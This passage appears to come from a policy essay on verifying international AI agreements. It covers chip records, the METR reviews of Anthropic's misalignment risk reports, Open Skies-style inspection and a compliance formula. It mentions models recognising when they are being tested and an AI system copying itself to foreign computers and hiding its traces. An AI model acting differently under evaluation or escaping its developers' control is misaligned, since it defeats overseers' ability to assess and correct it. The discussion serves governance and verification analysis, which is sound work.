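The company overlooked a break-in for about seven months even though it had complete access to its own records. It found the break-in only because it was preparing material for an outside examiner, which is some evidence that inspections help even before the inspectors arrive. A foreign government would probably not be satisfied with a search in which Claude reviewed its own behaviour.

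#### Testing the models

Tests of a model can reveal dangerous abilities or behaviour that chip records cannot, but the results are hard to interpret because models can often recognise a test. After the British institute's trouble with Mythos 5, both the institute and Anthropic found that newer models behaved better, but they disagreed about whether this was due to better training or to the models recognising that they were being tested. Two governments could therefore draw opposite conclusions about a model's safety from the same result.

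### What inspection gives away

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that monitoring is the main obstacle to rivals agreeing to limit their weapons, although both would save money by doing so. Inspectors must see enough to be sure that a state is complying, but what they see may also help its rival attack or overtake it. If one side needs to see more than the other can safely show, they won't reach an agreement, even when both would prefer one. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in the great powers' rivalry between the world wars, in the Cold War, and in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. By their count, these cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries.

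Their argument helps explain why Antarctica was comparatively easy to inspect. Inspectors there could go anywhere because governments had few secrets at their stations. But at an AI laboratory, the records that would show whether it is breaking a rule also show how to build its best model.

Two METR reviews from autumn 2026 show the problem on a small scale. The first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers did not intend. The review relied only on the company's internal report.

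Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough rather than because of the company's safeguards. But they considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but removed nothing from it.

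For the second review, METR had eleven weeks of much better access, including internal training data, scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. This let it estimate how fast Anthropic was progressing, and it concluded that the public report understated the acceleration. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions, but readers cannot check much of the evidence for them.

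In May, METR (2026) had also reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on automated research. It agreed that the risk was very low but thought the report did not show this. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". A careful outsider can catch such mistakes but, with the access METR has had so far, cannot prove that a model has no hidden aims. Chinese officials would also have little reason to accept an American nonprofit's word that a model has none.

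Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called embedded evaluators the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers that the evaluator METR is too small and too close to the company, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. This lack of secure authority matters most for a treaty. The Antarctic Treaty gives inspectors the right to enter, so they do not depend on their hosts' goodwill.

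### Work that rivals could share

Governments have found ways to limit what inspectors learn. Bucknall and colleagues mention the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory. The parties agreed in advance on the sensors and how much detail the sensors could record. The observed country could inspect the aircraft before the flight or provide its own. An equivalent for AI might let inspectors check a single fact, such as whether a data centre had carried out a training run above 10²⁴ operations, without seeing the code.

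Somebody would have to develop such tools, and both sides would have to trust them. Bucknall and colleagues asked which areas of technical safety research rivals could work on together, and judged each area by four risks. Joint work might make AI more capable everywhere, or help a rival catch up. It might also reveal sensitive information, or give one side a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a weakness in software that both will use.

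They examined four areas and found two especially suitable, research on verification and shared protocols. They did not aim to rank the areas definitively or compare their benefits. Cooperating on tests of whether an AI will help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons is harder, because the testers' knowledge is itself sensitive. Siddiqui and colleagues found that the United States and China agreed fairly well on the danger from such weapons, so governments may find it hardest to work together on some of the dangers they both recognise.

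Rival states have developed verification methods together before. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in a Joint Verification Experiment, which helped them make progress on limiting tests. Each side could see what the other's instruments recorded before its security depended on those instruments.

### The case against signing

The R Street Institute advises against signing any agreement because it considers a compliant AI programme "indistinguishable" from one that breaks the rules. It argues that counting a model's parameters reveals little about what the model can do, so AI has no measure comparable to a battleship's tonnage, and that a government that kept its word would fall behind one that cheated.

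Scher and colleagues had already proposed measuring the number of chips and the amount of computation. They are more convincing than R Street about the largest training runs, because a data centre with 100,000 chips does not look like an ordinary research office, and its records can show whether it is training a model. R Street is much more convincing about research, because two laboratories may have the same chips and use them equally heavily while one is making a model safer and the other is making it better at improving itself. The biological weapons ban had the same weakness, since a laboratory's equipment did not show whether its research was permitted.

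Coe and Vaynman's argument strengthens R Street's objection. When permitted and forbidden work look more alike, an inspector has to see more to tell them apart, and the laboratory has to reveal more secrets. Verification researchers can reply that future tools will let inspectors answer narrow questions, but governments would be relying on tools that have not yet been shown to work between rivals.

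It is better to choose red lines whose breaches leave evidence outside the laboratory. If an AI system copies itself to computers in another country, that country can examine them without sending anyone abroad. Breaches of the nuclear test ban could be detected in much the same way, since fallout reached other countries' instruments. The evidence may not show whose system it was, and the system might hide its traces. Still, checking this kind of red line requires much less access to laboratories than checking a ban on self-improvement.

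Companies have also made some progress. METR examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the same exercise in early 2026, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The four competitors accepted a common examiner and, with some exceptions noted in the report, removed nothing important to its conclusions. But all four are American companies that took part voluntarily, while R Street's argument is about governments that may be preparing for war with each other.

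### Verification in place of shared reasons

If inspectors caught every breach immediately, governments' reasons for accepting a limit would matter less, because cheating would gain them little. Real inspectors will miss some breaches. The earlier model of two states that choose each year whether to comply can allow for this. Let *q* be the chance that the other side discovers a secret breach in a given year. The cheating state receives *T* each year until its rival finds out, and *P* each year after that. Complying is at least as good when

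*q* ≥ (1 − δ)(*T* − *R*) / [δ(*R* − *P*)].

When *T* = 5, *P* = 1 and δ = 0.8, a state that values mutual compliance at 3 will comply if the yearly chance of discovery is at least 25 percent. If its reason for complying weakens and the value falls to 2, the chance must be at least 75 percent. If the value falls below 1.8, the state will cheat even if discovery is certain, because one year's advantage is worth more to it than the agreement.

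These numbers are invented too, but they show that verification can only partly make up for a weak reason to comply, and can't make up for having almost none. But the formula doesn't require the two states to have the same reason, so good verification could support a limit between governments that fear quite different things.

Inspectors would be less help when the rule needed changing. Suppose better algorithms let developers use 10²³ operations to build a model that used to take 10²⁴. Inspectors could confirm that nobody had crossed the old threshold, but a government that feared loss of control would want to lower it. One that had signed to avoid an expensive race might see no need, since its rival was still under the same limit. Scher and colleagues would let the parties modify the thresholds after the treaty took effect, under a council that would begin with only the United States and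 China. The two governments would then have to discuss how much danger they would accept, which they had avoided by agreeing only on the number.
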